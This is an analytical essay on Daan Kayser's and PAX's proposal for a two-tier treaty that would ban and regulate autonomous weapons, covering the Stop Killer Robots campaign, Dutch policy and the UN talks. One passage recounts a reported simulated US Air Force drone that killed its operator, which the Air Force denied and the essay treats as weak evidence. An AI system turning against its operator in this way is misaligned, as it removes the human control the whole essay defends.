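# Daan Kayser's case for meaningful human control and a treaty on autonomous weapons

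## Daan Kayser, PAX and the move from a ban to a two-part treaty

Daan Kayser leads the work on autonomous weapons at PAX, a peace organisation in Utrecht, the Netherlands. Once a person has switched them on, these weapons use sensor data to select and attack targets without anyone approving each attack. Kayser argues for an international treaty that would ban some of these weapons and set rules for the rest, so that people keep meaningful control over the use of force. PAX helped found the Stop Killer Robots coalition and write its policy, so the coalition's position is usually PAX's too, though not necessarily in Kayser's words.

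PAX's *Killer Robots*, a web page that mentions a 2024 UN resolution, lists Kayser as project leader for autonomous weapons. *Daan Kayser*, his author page at Clingendael Spectator, a Dutch think tank's magazine, places the job in PAX's humanitarian disarmament team. PAX first wrote about autonomous weapons in 2011. In 2013 it helped set up the coalition then called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and it has attended the UN talks in Geneva since 2014.

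### What the weapons are and where states discuss them

States have not agreed on a legal definition of autonomous weapons. Kayser uses the definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which covers any weapon that can "select and attack targets without human intervention". Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes using force against it, damaging it or destroying it. The definition describes a function, which a manufacturer can add to a drone, a tank or a ship.

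A person still decides to activate such a weapon, but may not know which object it will strike, or exactly when and where. Kayser is concerned about this gap in knowledge, not about autonomy in navigation or landing. One example is the Kargu, a small drone that can circle over an area looking for a preset type of target. UN investigators reported in 2021 that weapons of this kind in Libya were programmed so that they could attack without a data link to an operator. With many other new weapons, an operator still approves each attack, but Kayser pointed out in 2023 that this step is technically easy to remove.

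International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty, is a framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons. A 1995 protocol, for instance, banned blinding lasers before any army had used them. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014, at first informally and then, after a decision in December 2016, in a formal Group of Governmental Experts. They decide by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

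### A ban on weapons that did not exist yet

At its launch in London in April 2013, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) called for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, which it described as weapons able to select and attack targets without any human intervention. That is very nearly the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon, so its demand, read literally, was to ban the whole class that Kayser now proposes to divide in two.

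In practice, most people in the debate took "fully autonomous weapons" to mean future weapons. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the campaign, recorded that states at the April 2016 CCW meeting generally agreed that such weapons did not yet exist. *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2016) lists France, Israel, Russia and the United States among the governments that said so. Costa Rica wanted a ban before anyone built them, as with blinding lasers.

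Kayser was in the PAX delegation at that meeting, but his colleague Miriam Struyk read its statement. In it, PAX (2016) asked for new international law prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons and for formal negotiations on a CCW protocol to begin in 2017. Struyk put ethical objections ahead of the legal and military ones. PAX also urged states to affirm the need for meaningful human control over the capacity to select and attack targets. Such control is central to Kayser's present proposal, but at the time the campaign sought to secure it by banning the weapons that lacked it.

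A ban of this kind depends heavily on how states define the banned class, and the first large survey with Kayser's name on it shows how far apart they were. Kayser and Denk (2017), in *Keeping Control*, collected the positions of the European Union's member states, the members of the European Free Trade Association and the Holy See. They used public statements, working papers and national policies, along with foreign ministries' written answers to PAX's questions. The definitions they found included these:

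- The United Kingdom kept the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand higher-level intent. On that basis it held that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist and might never exist.
- France required a total absence of human supervision, with no communication link to the chain of command.
- The Netherlands counted some existing weapons, such as the Harpy, as autonomous. It kept "fully autonomous" for machines that could learn, form their own rules of conduct and escape human control, and thought it unlikely that anyone would develop these within the next few decades.
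- Norway, without settling on a legal definition, meant weapons that search for, identify and attack targets with no operator intervening. It set aside highly automatic systems already in service under tight limits of place and time.

Kayser and Denk warned readers to check which definition a state was using before interpreting its position. The choice of definition seems to have a larger practical consequence, since a government using the Dutch one could support a ban on fully autonomous weapons without giving up anything it owned or planned to buy.

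The survey's main request was that states decide quickly where the line lies between acceptable and unacceptable autonomy, and which decisions must stay under human control. That wording allows some autonomy, but it did not mark a change of policy. On 13 November 2017, the week PAX released the survey, Kayser was listed as a speaker at a campaign briefing at the UN titled "Rationale for Banning Fully Autonomous Weapons". Wareham, in *The urgent need to retain human control of weapon systems*, published the same day, still asked for an absolute ban. PAX also released a second report that week, on weapons that could already select and attack targets with automated functions, including loitering munitions, which wait over an area until they find something to strike. The call for a pre-emptive ban was becoming hard to reconcile with the weapons already on the market.

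In March 2018 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, submitted a paper to the CCW calling for a binding instrument with both "prohibitions and regulations". Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, quoted the paper and welcomed it. The campaign kept a separate count of states that wanted a ban, which reached 26 that spring. It defined the weapons as those that identify, select and apply force to targets without meaningful human control.

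Kayser addressed the CCW in person for PAX on 29 August 2018, with the title "Program Leader Killer Robots". Struyk had spoken for PAX at the April session. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists PAX's contribution under the session on possible responses to the weapons, where states proposed treaties, declarations or other measures. Kayser thanked the states that had put forward concrete options and took their proposals as a sign that most states saw the need for a concrete outcome (PAX, 2018).

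The campaign's speakers at the UN General Assembly in these years came from other organisations or from its own staff. Peter Asaro, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, read the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the UN General Assembly First Committee* (2018). Marta Kosmyna, the campaign's lead for Silicon Valley, read its *Statement to the UN General Assembly First Committee* (2019). Both statements described the coalition as working to "preemptively ban" fully autonomous weapons, the second as late as 18 October 2019.

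### Companies, and then the two-part treaty

A few weeks before Kosmyna spoke, Kayser and Alice Beck, who had also updated the European survey together (Kayser and Beck (2018), in *Crunch Time*), argued in Clingendael Spectator's *Don't Be Evil* (2019) that technology companies should state their red lines in public. Their evidence came from a PAX report on fifty companies in twelve countries. PAX ranked each company by whether it was developing relevant technology, whether it worked on relevant military projects and whether it had committed not to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons. It rated seven companies as best practice, 22 as medium concern and 21, including Amazon and Microsoft, as high concern.

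Kayser and Beck wanted each company to make a public commitment and back it with an ethics committee to assess every new project, contract clauses forbidding the use of its technology in such weapons, and open discussion with employees. They wanted these measures because the same technology often has both civilian and military uses. They described the DroneBullet, a small Canadian drone that uses machine vision to find and ram other drones. They wrote that it could easily work against other targets if someone loaded a different target library, and that the maker was already adapting it to carry a warhead.

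The op-ed falls between the two framings. Kayser and Beck did not object to all military AI, and they worried about a gradual loss of the human role as weapons improved. But they still defined lethal autonomous weapons as those without meaningful human control, and they ended by hoping such weapons would "remain science fiction".

The clearest break came in November 2019, when the campaign published elements for a treaty. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic prepared them, and Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) explains how they fit together. The important change is in the scope, which covers every weapon that selects and engages targets by processing sensor data, whether or not a human has enough control over it. States would accept a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. They would ban weapons that by their nature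 lack such control, and weapons that use data such as weight, heat or sound to select people as targets. For all other weapons within the scope, they would accept positive obligations, meaning steps a state must take to keep control in practice.

Human Rights Watch argued for this design, saying that a general duty can close loopholes that the drafters of the specific bans did not foresee. It also said that drafters do not have to predict every future technology, because the duty concerns conduct (the use of force) and not a particular machine.

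On 14 November 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots still spoke of a "ban treaty", telling the CCW that it wanted a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons and preserve meaningful human control. Its wording was more selective a year later, when Wareham (2020), in *Statement by Campaign Coordinator Mary Wareham*, said that "certain" autonomous weapons were unacceptable in themselves and that states must prohibit them, because they would undermine human dignity.

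PAX's policy brief *Waarom een verdrag voor autonome wapens noodzakelijk is* ("Why a treaty on autonomous weapons is necessary") set out the two-part treaty for a Dutch audience. It names Kayser as the contact, not as the author. The brief appears to date from 2021, since it cites an opinion poll from that January and looks ahead to a CCW conference at the end of the year. A diagram shows the treaty resting on two pillars, regulation and prohibition.

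The brief also addresses the problem of definitions that the 2017 survey had exposed. PAX wrote that the Dutch government's idea of a fully autonomous weapon was something no country or army would want, and so left a great deal of room for other, equally undesirable weapons. PAX proposed a sharper definition of fully autonomous weapons, in line with the weapons the treaty would ban. It also objected to the government's condition that a weapon counts as autonomous only if nobody can stop the attack once it has begun. PAX argued that the ability to step in may be one way a person exercises control, so it should not decide whether a weapon falls under the rules at all.

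Kayser restated the proposal under their own name in 2023. It has the same structure as in the brief, and Kayser credits the campaign's policy, which PAX had co-developed as a member of the steering committee. Kayser added that the treaty should prevent "digital dehumanisation", the campaign's term for reducing people to data that machines then act on. The term was new to Kayser's case, but PAX had already written in 2021 that it is unethical to reduce a human being to zeros and ones. Kayser also asked more of the weapon's user, who in the brief had to be able to estimate the effects of an attack and judge whether they were acceptable, but in 2023 had to be able to "predict, control and explain" them. Later that year, *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023) discussed the legal and moral questions that trends in weapon autonomy raise.

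Other speakers for the campaign have recently taken similar positions. At the CCW in September 2025, Roos Boer of PAX spoke for the campaign and asked for a wider treaty that includes a specific ban on systems that target people (PAX, *Machines should not decide on life and death*, 2025). In October 2025, Yanitra Kumaraguru told the General Assembly on behalf of Stop Killer Robots (2025) that the coalition wanted a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons.

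### How much changed

The campaign's earlier texts defined the weapon to be banned by its lack of meaningful human control, so a weapon with enough control fell outside the proposed treaty. The two-part treaty would also cover weapons with enough control, including ones that armies already own, and would place duties on the states that use them. Kayser now concedes that a weapon that finds its own target can be legitimate if its user keeps enough control over the effects. But the newer proposal is stricter in one respect than a ban defined by lack of control, because it would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people even if a user could control them.

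Other parts of the case have hardly changed. In 2016, as now, PAX wanted a binding treaty with meaningful human control as the test. It was also already impatient with the CCW. Struyk said that year that PAX welcomed the talks there, "but not indefinitely".

In Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA meeting on autonomous weapons systems* (2025), Salena Barry, speaking for the coalition, recalled that people saw autonomous weapons as "a future problem" when the campaign began, and said that this was no longer so. Her remark is consistent with the move from a pre-emptive ban to rules for weapons in use, but she was describing the weapons, not the design of the treaty, so it does not establish why the framing changed.

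## What the treaty would prohibit and what it would regulate

Kayser (2023) set out the whole proposal in *Why a treaty on autonomous weapons is necessary and feasible*, a short article in *Ethics and Information Technology*. Diplomats often call the proposal's two-part design the two-tier approach.

The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use with meaningful human control, and those whose target profiles represent people. A target profile is the set of sensor readings that a weapon treats as a target, such as the heat and shape of a tank. The treaty would regulate all other autonomous weapons through the positive obligations.

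### Control over effects

Kayser uses "meaningful human control" to mean that the people who use a weapon can "predict, control and explain" the effects of an attack on the target and its surroundings. They do not have to steer the weapon to have this control. If they confine it to a small area, a short time and one type of target, they limit what it can do, and may be able to tell in advance what a strike would hit and what else it would damage. Others in the UN debate prefer to speak of human judgement. Kayser agrees that people must keep exercising judgement, but considers control over the effects the main purpose of the human role.

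Kayser and Pletsch, who developed the proposal further in their October 2023 report, argue that users must be able to predict a weapon's effects before an attack, in order to judge whether the attack is lawful and morally acceptable, and explain those effects afterwards, so that others can hold someone accountable. To do this, users must understand how the weapon works, know the place where it will operate, and be able to limit what it does. Kayser and Pletsch compare understanding the weapon to driving, which requires knowing how the car will respond but not how its engine works. Above all, users need to know what will trigger an attack. Kayser and Pletsch also admit that "the user" is a simplification, since intelligence officers, legal advisers, commanders and operators all make some of the decisions.

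A weapon fails the test if how it functions makes any of this impossible. Kayser calls such weapons fully autonomous and gives the example of weapons that use machine learning to change critical mission parameters by themselves during deployment.

For weapons that can pass the test, Kayser proposes that users understand the weapon and the context of the attack, that the weapon be reliable and predictable, and that its use have limits in time, area and type of target. In its Dutch policy brief, PAX had already sorted such measures into three groups:

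- Decision-making measures help a person decide whether using force would be lawful and ethical. They include knowledge of the surroundings and of the system, and enough time to think.
- Technological measures are part of the weapon itself. They include predictability, reliability, a way to pass usable information to the operator and, possibly, a way for a person to step in after activation.
- Operational measures restrict when and where the weapon works and what it may attack. One of them limits the delay between a person's legal assessment and the system's use of force.

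PAX did not think any of these measures was sufficient alone. States would combine them to suit the situation, and might need a different degree of control on the open sea than in a town.

One of PAX's criticisms of Dutch policy reflects the same concern with effects. The government wanted meaningful human control within the targeting cycle, the military process that runs from setting objectives to assessing the results of a strike. PAX replied that this specifies when people exercise control but not what they control. For instance, a commander might approve a list of target types days before a strike. A government could count that as control even if nobody could foresee what the weapon would hit. PAX accepted that decisions made early in the cycle, or even during the weapon's design, can help if they contribute to control over the effects.

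PAX's objection to the Dutch condition that nobody can stop the attack also matters in practice, because the condition would let a manufacturer take a weapon out of the category by adding an abort button, even one that no operator could press in time. States at the UN have since moved towards PAX's view. The Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling text* (2025), an evolving draft of elements for an agreement, lists timely deactivation among the measures for controlling autonomous weapons.

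### The legal and ethical grounds

Kayser argues that international humanitarian law addresses people, not machines, so those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge in context whether it is lawful. That is difficult, perhaps impossible, for someone who does not know what the weapon will strike, or when and where. It is also unclear who would be held responsible for a violation.

Targeting people raises a further legal problem because a person's status, unlike a tank's, can change within moments. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from the British non-profit organisation Article 36, sets out the rules. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Attackers may not target fighters who have clearly shown an intention to surrender or whom wounds or sickness have left defenceless, and they must do everything feasible to check a person's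 status. A sensor can register body heat, a human outline or perhaps a rifle, but this may not show that someone is trying to surrender.

Kayser argues on ethical grounds that nobody should delegate decisions about life and death to algorithms, because reducing people to data points and removing human moral agency from the decision to kill them offends their dignity. Kayser and Pletsch describe the concerns about targeting people as mainly moral, but they also warn of bias. They cite research by Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini on face-recognition software, which misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and white men 0.8% of the time. Those figures are most relevant to weapons that would try to tell individuals or groups apart, and less relevant to a weapon that looks for body heat.

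### A hypothetical example

Suppose an army launches a munition that searches 10 square kilometres for 30 minutes and dives on any armoured vehicle it finds. Neither Kayser nor PAX uses this example. The treaty would cover the munition because it chooses its target from sensor data.

This could well be legal in open desert, or at sea, where the targets might be amphibious vehicles heading for a beach. The user may know that there are no civilians in the area, that the blast will fall on sand or water, and which shapes and heat signatures will trigger a strike. The positive obligations still apply, so software that often mistook lorries for armoured vehicles would make the weapon too unreliable to use. But the test does not settle whether 30 minutes is too long. An area of this size is a little over 3 kilometres across, and a car at 60 kilometres an hour could cross it in about three minutes,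 so the user's knowledge of who is there could go out of date several times during one search.

If the same munition is sent over a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, its search area holds about 100,000 people. The user cannot tell whether it will find a vehicle in an empty depot or beside a block of flats, and so cannot weigh the likely civilian harm against the military gain. The duty to limit time, area and targets rules out this use. The ban on uncontrollable weapons does not obviously apply, because the munition could pass that test in the desert. The user might comply with the duty by searching a single street under observation for two minutes, but Kayser gives no figure at which a search becomes acceptable. Kayser suggests in a footnote that one could argue against any use in populated areas, because autonomous weapons are inherently unpredictable. That rule would be much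 easier to apply, but it is not part of Kayser's proposal.

If the munition targeted people instead of vehicles, the ban on human target profiles would prohibit it over the desert as well as the city, however small the area and however well the user could predict the result. The ban would not cover the original munition, even though a strike on an armoured vehicle will probably kill the crew.

Finally, suppose the munition again targets vehicles, but its software can rewrite the target profile in flight and might add buses to it. The user no longer knows what will trigger an attack, so the weapon fails the test even over empty desert. Kayser gives this kind of weapon as an example of a fully autonomous one. Software that adjusts its heat threshold as the ground warms up is a borderline case, because it also changes a parameter and the word "critical" does not settle whether that change counts.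 The rolling text has a similar weakness, because it rules out only changes that "significantly" modify the mission without human intervention. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that observers at an online consultation in January 2026 were already worried about that word.

PAX's brief proposes that the user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the specific environment, a standard it took from a 2020 report by the ICRC and a Stockholm peace research institute. The lack of numbers does not rule out the proposal, since humanitarian law already depends on similar standards, such as proportionality. But without numbers, two states could join the same treaty and allow quite different searches for targets.

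### How newer technology strains the test

Some autonomous weapons have been in service for years without much controversy. Kayser and Pletsch point to the Goalkeeper and the Phalanx, air defence systems that shoot down incoming projectiles. These systems stay in one place, have a simple target profile, and have users close by who can switch them off. A munition that flies off to search for vehicles does not stay in one place or near its user.

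Artificial intelligence makes it harder to understand what will trigger an attack, because even the designers of many machine-learning systems cannot trace how the software arrived at a result. Users may be unable to predict which features will set off a strike or to explain a mistaken one. Kayser and Pletsch do not treat this problem as unavoidable, and mention work by Rudin and Radin suggesting that models people can understand are sometimes accurate enough to replace opaque ones. They also worry about speed. In a 2020 exercise, the US Army cut the time between detecting a target and being able to fire on it from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. The exercise is relevant to PAX's demand that people have enough time to decide, though it is not evidence about weapons that choose their own targets.

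Kayser and Pletsch's evidence that AI behaves unexpectedly is uneven. Their chapter opens with a story about a simulated US Air Force drone that killed its operator. The Air Force denied that the test took place, and Kayser and Pletsch reply that it could have happened, which is a weak basis for an argument. The fatal collision between an Uber test car and a pedestrian is better evidence. They attribute it to developers who had not accounted for jaywalking. Other examples are dated, such as ChatGPT insisting that 220 is less than 200.

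Better AI would solve only part of the problem. The user of a recognition system that is right 999 times in 1,000 can predict its results well, but may be unable to explain the one error. Kayser's test requires both prediction and explanation, so on a strict reading the treaty would ban a very accurate weapon if nobody could explain its mistakes. Kayser and Pletsch do not say whether they would accept that result.

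Automatic target recognition allows a weapon to look for more complicated things than a projectile in the sky, which makes it harder for the user to know what might match. It also complicates the ban on targeting people. The maker of the Blowfish, a two-metre uncrewed helicopter, says that it can identify vehicles, drones or people, so the same aircraft might be legal or illegal depending on a software setting. Swarms, in which several weapons cooperate, are harder still because the user has to foresee the combined effect of machines that respond to one another. Kayser's proposed limits on time, area and target type do not directly address this. The rolling text adds a limit on the number of attacks a system can carry out by itself, which might help.

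### The dispute over a ban on targeting people

States have been more willing to accept the proposal's provisions on control than its ban on targeting people. The rolling text of December 2025 prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. It also recommends limits on area, duration and types of target, much as Kayser does. It does not ban targeting people as such, though it prohibits attacks on civilians, which are already illegal. One clause recommends that states restrict the weapons to "military objects" to reduce civilian harm. Read literally, this excludes people as targets, but it is not a prohibition.

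Advocates had pressed for more throughout. Stop Killer Robots complained in August 2024 that the draft left out the ethical problems with targeting people, and at the January 2026 consultation some observers asked for an explicit ban. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, published that June, placed weapons that directly target humans in the prohibited tier. In a working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) recommended a ban on systems "designed or used" to target humans, which would also cover a Blowfish set to look for people. It wanted to limit other weapons to objectives that are military by nature, such as a tank, which would rule out a bridge that troops happen to be using.

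The ICRC nevertheless considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations without these additions. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states that were also ready to negotiate from it. These states were willing to start without a ban on targeting people, but they were not rejecting one, since negotiators could still have added it.

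The final session in September appears to have weakened the draft. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained afterwards that the experts had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Yu (2026) wrote in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relying on a report with anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats had removed a requirement for "predictable and reliable" operation, which is also one of Kayser's positive obligations. Nothing in the chair's summary of the agreed elements suggests that states added a ban on targeting people. In November, states failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026).

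On 3 December, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called on states to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Kayser also makes the moral argument stated in its title. Campaigners also have a legal precedent. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) compares the proposal to the ban on anti-personnel landmines, which are also triggered by sensors and used against people. As ICRC (2026) recalled in a paper that March, states at first only restricted those mines, then banned them completely because of their indiscriminate effects.

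The parallel with the landmine treaty is close, since that treaty left anti-vehicle mines legal. But a future sensor might distinguish a soldier from a child fairly well, which a pressure plate cannot do. The precedent therefore gives more support to the legal argument, that machines cannot reliably recognise who is protected, than to the claim that targeting people by sensor is wrong in itself.

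Russia opposes any new prohibitions. It told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for them, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Türkiye said that the references to control in the experts' final report neither create a new legal standard nor require constant direct control. Kayser would agree that control need not be constant or direct, but he wants the new legal standard that Türkiye rules out.

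A deeper objection concerns the argument from dignity. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that the strongest version of this argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the weapon is just the means by which a commander kills, then whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention, on what people think respect for an enemy requires. Sparrow still thinks disrespect of this kind is enough to justify a prohibition.

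The objection is a particular problem for Kayser because the first half of the proposal treats the user as the one who decides, provided that the user can predict, control and explain the effects. If that holds for a strike on a tank and its crew, it is not obvious why human agency disappears when the same user, with the same degree of control, sends the weapon against soldiers on foot. Kayser's other arguments are stronger here, because soldiers on foot can surrender or be wounded during the search, and the user may have no way of knowing. The ban also has a practical advantage that Kayser does not mention. An army can check whether a weapon has a human target profile without first deciding how large an area, or how many minutes, is too much.

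## Whether new law is needed and whether rivals would ignore it

Two objections to a treaty are that international humanitarian law already deals with autonomous weapons and that rival states would build them whatever the treaty's members did. PAX and Kayser have had to answer both at home in the Netherlands, where official advisers, ministers and MPs have argued over autonomous weapons since 2015.

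### The case for relying on existing law

In October 2015, two bodies that advise the Dutch government, one on foreign policy (AIV) and one on international law (CAVV), set out the first objection in detail in *Autonome wapensystemen*. They argued that the law binds people, so it does not matter whether a machine could ever apply the rules by itself. A commander decides to use the weapon and a soldier activates it, and they must judge beforehand whether the attack will spare civilians as the law requires, without knowing which individual object the weapon will strike. The advisers thought this would usually be possible at sea, under water, in the air and in thinly populated areas, but difficult in many other places.

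They also denied that autonomous weapons create a gap in accountability. In their view, liability shifts to the commander who orders the weapon's use and the soldier who switches it on. If the weapon is very complex, or a long time will pass before it attacks, the commander must be more cautious and cannot later use either fact to excuse a failure to foresee the result.

On this view, lawyers can derive the standard of meaningful human control from existing rules. The advisers wanted a guide to interpreting those rules. They also wanted wider use of the legal reviews that Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. They considered a ban or moratorium neither desirable nor feasible. Inspectors can look for plutonium, but the software and hardware for an autonomous weapon have civilian uses, so anyone can buy them. Only five states had supported a ban or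 moratorium at that year's CCW meeting.

Gruiters, PAX's director, and Struyk, the head of its killer robots programme, replied in the newspaper NRC Handelsblad that November. They agreed with the advisers that weapons without meaningful human control were undesirable. But they thought it naive to trust every state to review its own weapons realistically, since states often interpret the law to suit themselves. They also pointed out that chemical weapons had been banned even though the technology behind them has civilian uses.

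PAX gave a fuller answer in its 2021 brief, for which Kayser was the contact. States at the CCW disagree about how much human control the law requires and what form it should take, and a treaty could specify both. It could also settle who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon breaks the law. PAX also argued that humanitarian law governs only the use of weapons in wartime. A treaty could cover their development, production and spread in peacetime, with export controls and a group of international experts to check compliance. PAX cited landmines and cluster munitions as precedents. It thought existing law should already have ruled them out, because they do not distinguish civilians from fighters, but armies used them for decades until treaties explicitly banned them.

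The Red Cross has taken a similar position. Salima Belhaj, an MP for the liberal party D66, wrote in answers to the Tweede Kamer (2021), the Dutch lower house, that the Red Cross considers existing law a good basis but not sufficient.

PAX's claim about peacetime is too broad, because Article 36 requires a legal review of new weapons before anyone uses them. But each state reviews its own weapons, and in 2022 the Dutch government was still urging other states to set up a review procedure. The argument from precedent is more persuasive. The advisers relied on commanders not to use weapons whose effects they could not foresee, and the history of landmines suggests that a general rule may not achieve this. A treaty would do better only if its limits were more specific than such a rule. Kayser's proposal gives no figures for area or time, so negotiators would have to settle much of the detail.

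### The change in Dutch policy

In April 2022 the advisers changed their minds about a ban. The main new recommendation in AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022) was that the government actively pursue a ban on fully autonomous weapons through a new CCW protocol. The advisers also wanted further regulation of weapons that people can still control, which they called "semi-autonomous". They explained that states and others had greatly expanded their work on such weapons since 2015.

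Their legal reasoning changed much less. They still held that existing law forbids weapons without human control, so a ban would make that prohibition explicit rather than create a new one. PAX had made a similar argument about landmines, and by this point the dispute over whether "new" law was necessary had become partly about wording.

The Dutch cabinet accepted the recommendation in full. In the *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022), a letter to parliament of 17 June, ministers wrote that the Netherlands had long been among the states that wanted to clarify existing law but were not ready to endorse a ban. They now promised to work for a ban, with some conditions. The definition should not cover the Goalkeeper or the Patriot air defence missile system, the states that develop autonomous weapons would need to join, and the armed forces had to remain free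 to study fully autonomous weapons that an opponent might use.

There is no good evidence that PAX caused the shift, although it had campaigned for a treaty for years and Belhaj had published a policy paper on autonomous weapons in June 2021. Ministers presented the new policy as a response to their advisers, who pointed to the growth in autonomous weapons.

A parliamentary committee debated the letter on 5 October 2022, the same day de Volkskrant published an op-ed by Kayser and his PAX colleague Jip van Dort. The Socialist MP Jasper van Dijk quoted the op-ed at the start of the debate (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2022). In the quoted passage, Kayser and Van Dort warned that a frightening new era was close, in which sensors and algorithms would select and attack targets, and urged states to set limits quickly while they still could. Van Dijk agreed completely, though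 Van Dort had previously worked for his party.

The foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, said that the government ultimately had the same goal as PAX and the Red Cross, but he rejected a rule against targeting people. He preferred to follow the law of war, which distinguishes combatants from everyone else. The defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, responded to the op-ed by saying that the law protects civilians, that the Netherlands would test any new weapon against it, and that failing to invest in the technology would itself be a security risk. Her response did not address Kayser's objection to targeting people by sensor, which applies to soldiers too.

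### The fear of falling behind

Rob de Wijk of the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a think tank, discussed killer robots with Kayser on Dutch radio on 1 October 2021. HCSS quotes De Wijk as saying that countries will certainly use them and that an arms race will follow, especially because autonomous systems can keep a country's own people from being killed. In a column on the HCSS website that August, Bolder (2021) had called Belhaj's paper an indictment of an inevitable development and criticised it for ignoring less friendly countries with different moral and legal standards.

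Derk Boswijk, a Christian Democrat MP, developed the argument further in the October 2022 debate. Boswijk said that renouncing autonomous weapons might seem ethical, but questioned how ethical it was to leave a country vulnerable to others that invest in them, or to send soldiers where machines could go. Boswijk also worried that a treaty could fail just when it was needed, as the INF treaty on intermediate-range missiles had when one party broke it, and that a similar surprise with autonomous weapons could be worse than one with mines or cluster bombs. Boswijk doubted that Europe could set the standard, believing that China already did, and did not rule out a treaty but wanted the Netherlands to sign one only together with NATO.

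Peter Valstar of the VVD, then the largest governing party, said that limits make little sense if nobody can verify that opponents observe them. He also objected to banning a weapon at home while expecting the Americans to use it to defend the Netherlands.

In a 2023 written reply that closely follows PAX's 2021 brief, Kayser argues that armies can gain the military advantage of autonomy while keeping weapons under meaningful human control, and that a country can defend itself against fully autonomous weapons without using them. Any lead would be temporary because the weapons would spread to many other states and groups. Without rules, Kayser expects an arms race and a lower threshold for going to war. Autonomous weapons might also react to one another in unforeseen ways and accidentally start or escalate a conflict.

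De Wijk and Kayser therefore expect much the same arms race. De Wijk says states will want these weapons because they save soldiers' lives, but that could also help to explain why the weapons might lower the threshold for war. The two disagree about whether a treaty can change this. Kayser thinks a widely supported treaty would slow the spread of the weapons, stigmatise their use and influence even states that don't join. That is plausible, but Kayser offers little evidence that a treaty would restrain a major military power that saw a large advantage in the weapons.

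Control in Kayser's sense does not require a radio link, which strengthens the claim about controlled autonomy. Even if an enemy jammed its signals, an army could still launch a weapon that looks only for tanks, in a small area, for ten minutes. But the same argument cannot justify the ban on targeting people, which covers controlled weapons too. An army that respected this ban might have to fight one that hunted infantry with drones. Kayser may think the moral gain outweighs this disadvantage. Even a temporary lead can matter a great deal to a country at war, including one that lasts only a few months.

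### Defence against drone swarms

Boswijk's most concrete example was a drone swarm, which people cannot stop unaided because there are too many targets moving too fast. Belhaj had mentioned a swarm of twenty drones flying at 70 kilometres an hour. If a ship first detected such a swarm 2 kilometres away, its crew would have about 100 seconds, or five seconds per drone.

Kayser's article does not discuss this case, but the terms of the proposal suggest that an automatic defence would usually be lawful. Neither ban applies to a gun that fires at small objects flying towards the ship, because it does not have a human target profile and its user can foresee what it will hit. The positive obligations would require the crew to limit the area and duration of automatic fire and to know whether friendly aircraft or civilian drones might match the target profile, but would not require a person to approve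 each shot. Ollongren told MPs that the Goalkeeper's crew already decide where it points and whether it may fire automatically.

This would be harder to justify over a city, because stray rounds and debris would fall on people and the user would have to foresee that as well. Interceptors that flew out and coordinated with one another would raise the problem of predicting their combined behaviour. The treaty would prohibit interceptors that also searched for the people who had launched the drones.

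Boswijk was open to allowing autonomous air defence at fixed sites and on ships, with different rules for more mobile weapons. Kayser's proposal is compatible with that, so the swarm is a weak objection to the treaty, though it is a good reason to define the bans carefully.

### What has happened in Libya and Ukraine

The best-known case Kayser cites is the Kargu drone in Libya. The sentence Kayser quotes from the UN investigators describes only how the weapons were programmed. It does not establish that any strike happened without an operator's involvement, or that such a strike killed anyone.

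Two reports from Ukraine contain more detail. The earlier incident is a 2024 test near Bakhmut, which became widely known through New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The article's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports him as saying that quadcopters flew to the front line and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to attack any target in a set area. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said of the drone, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

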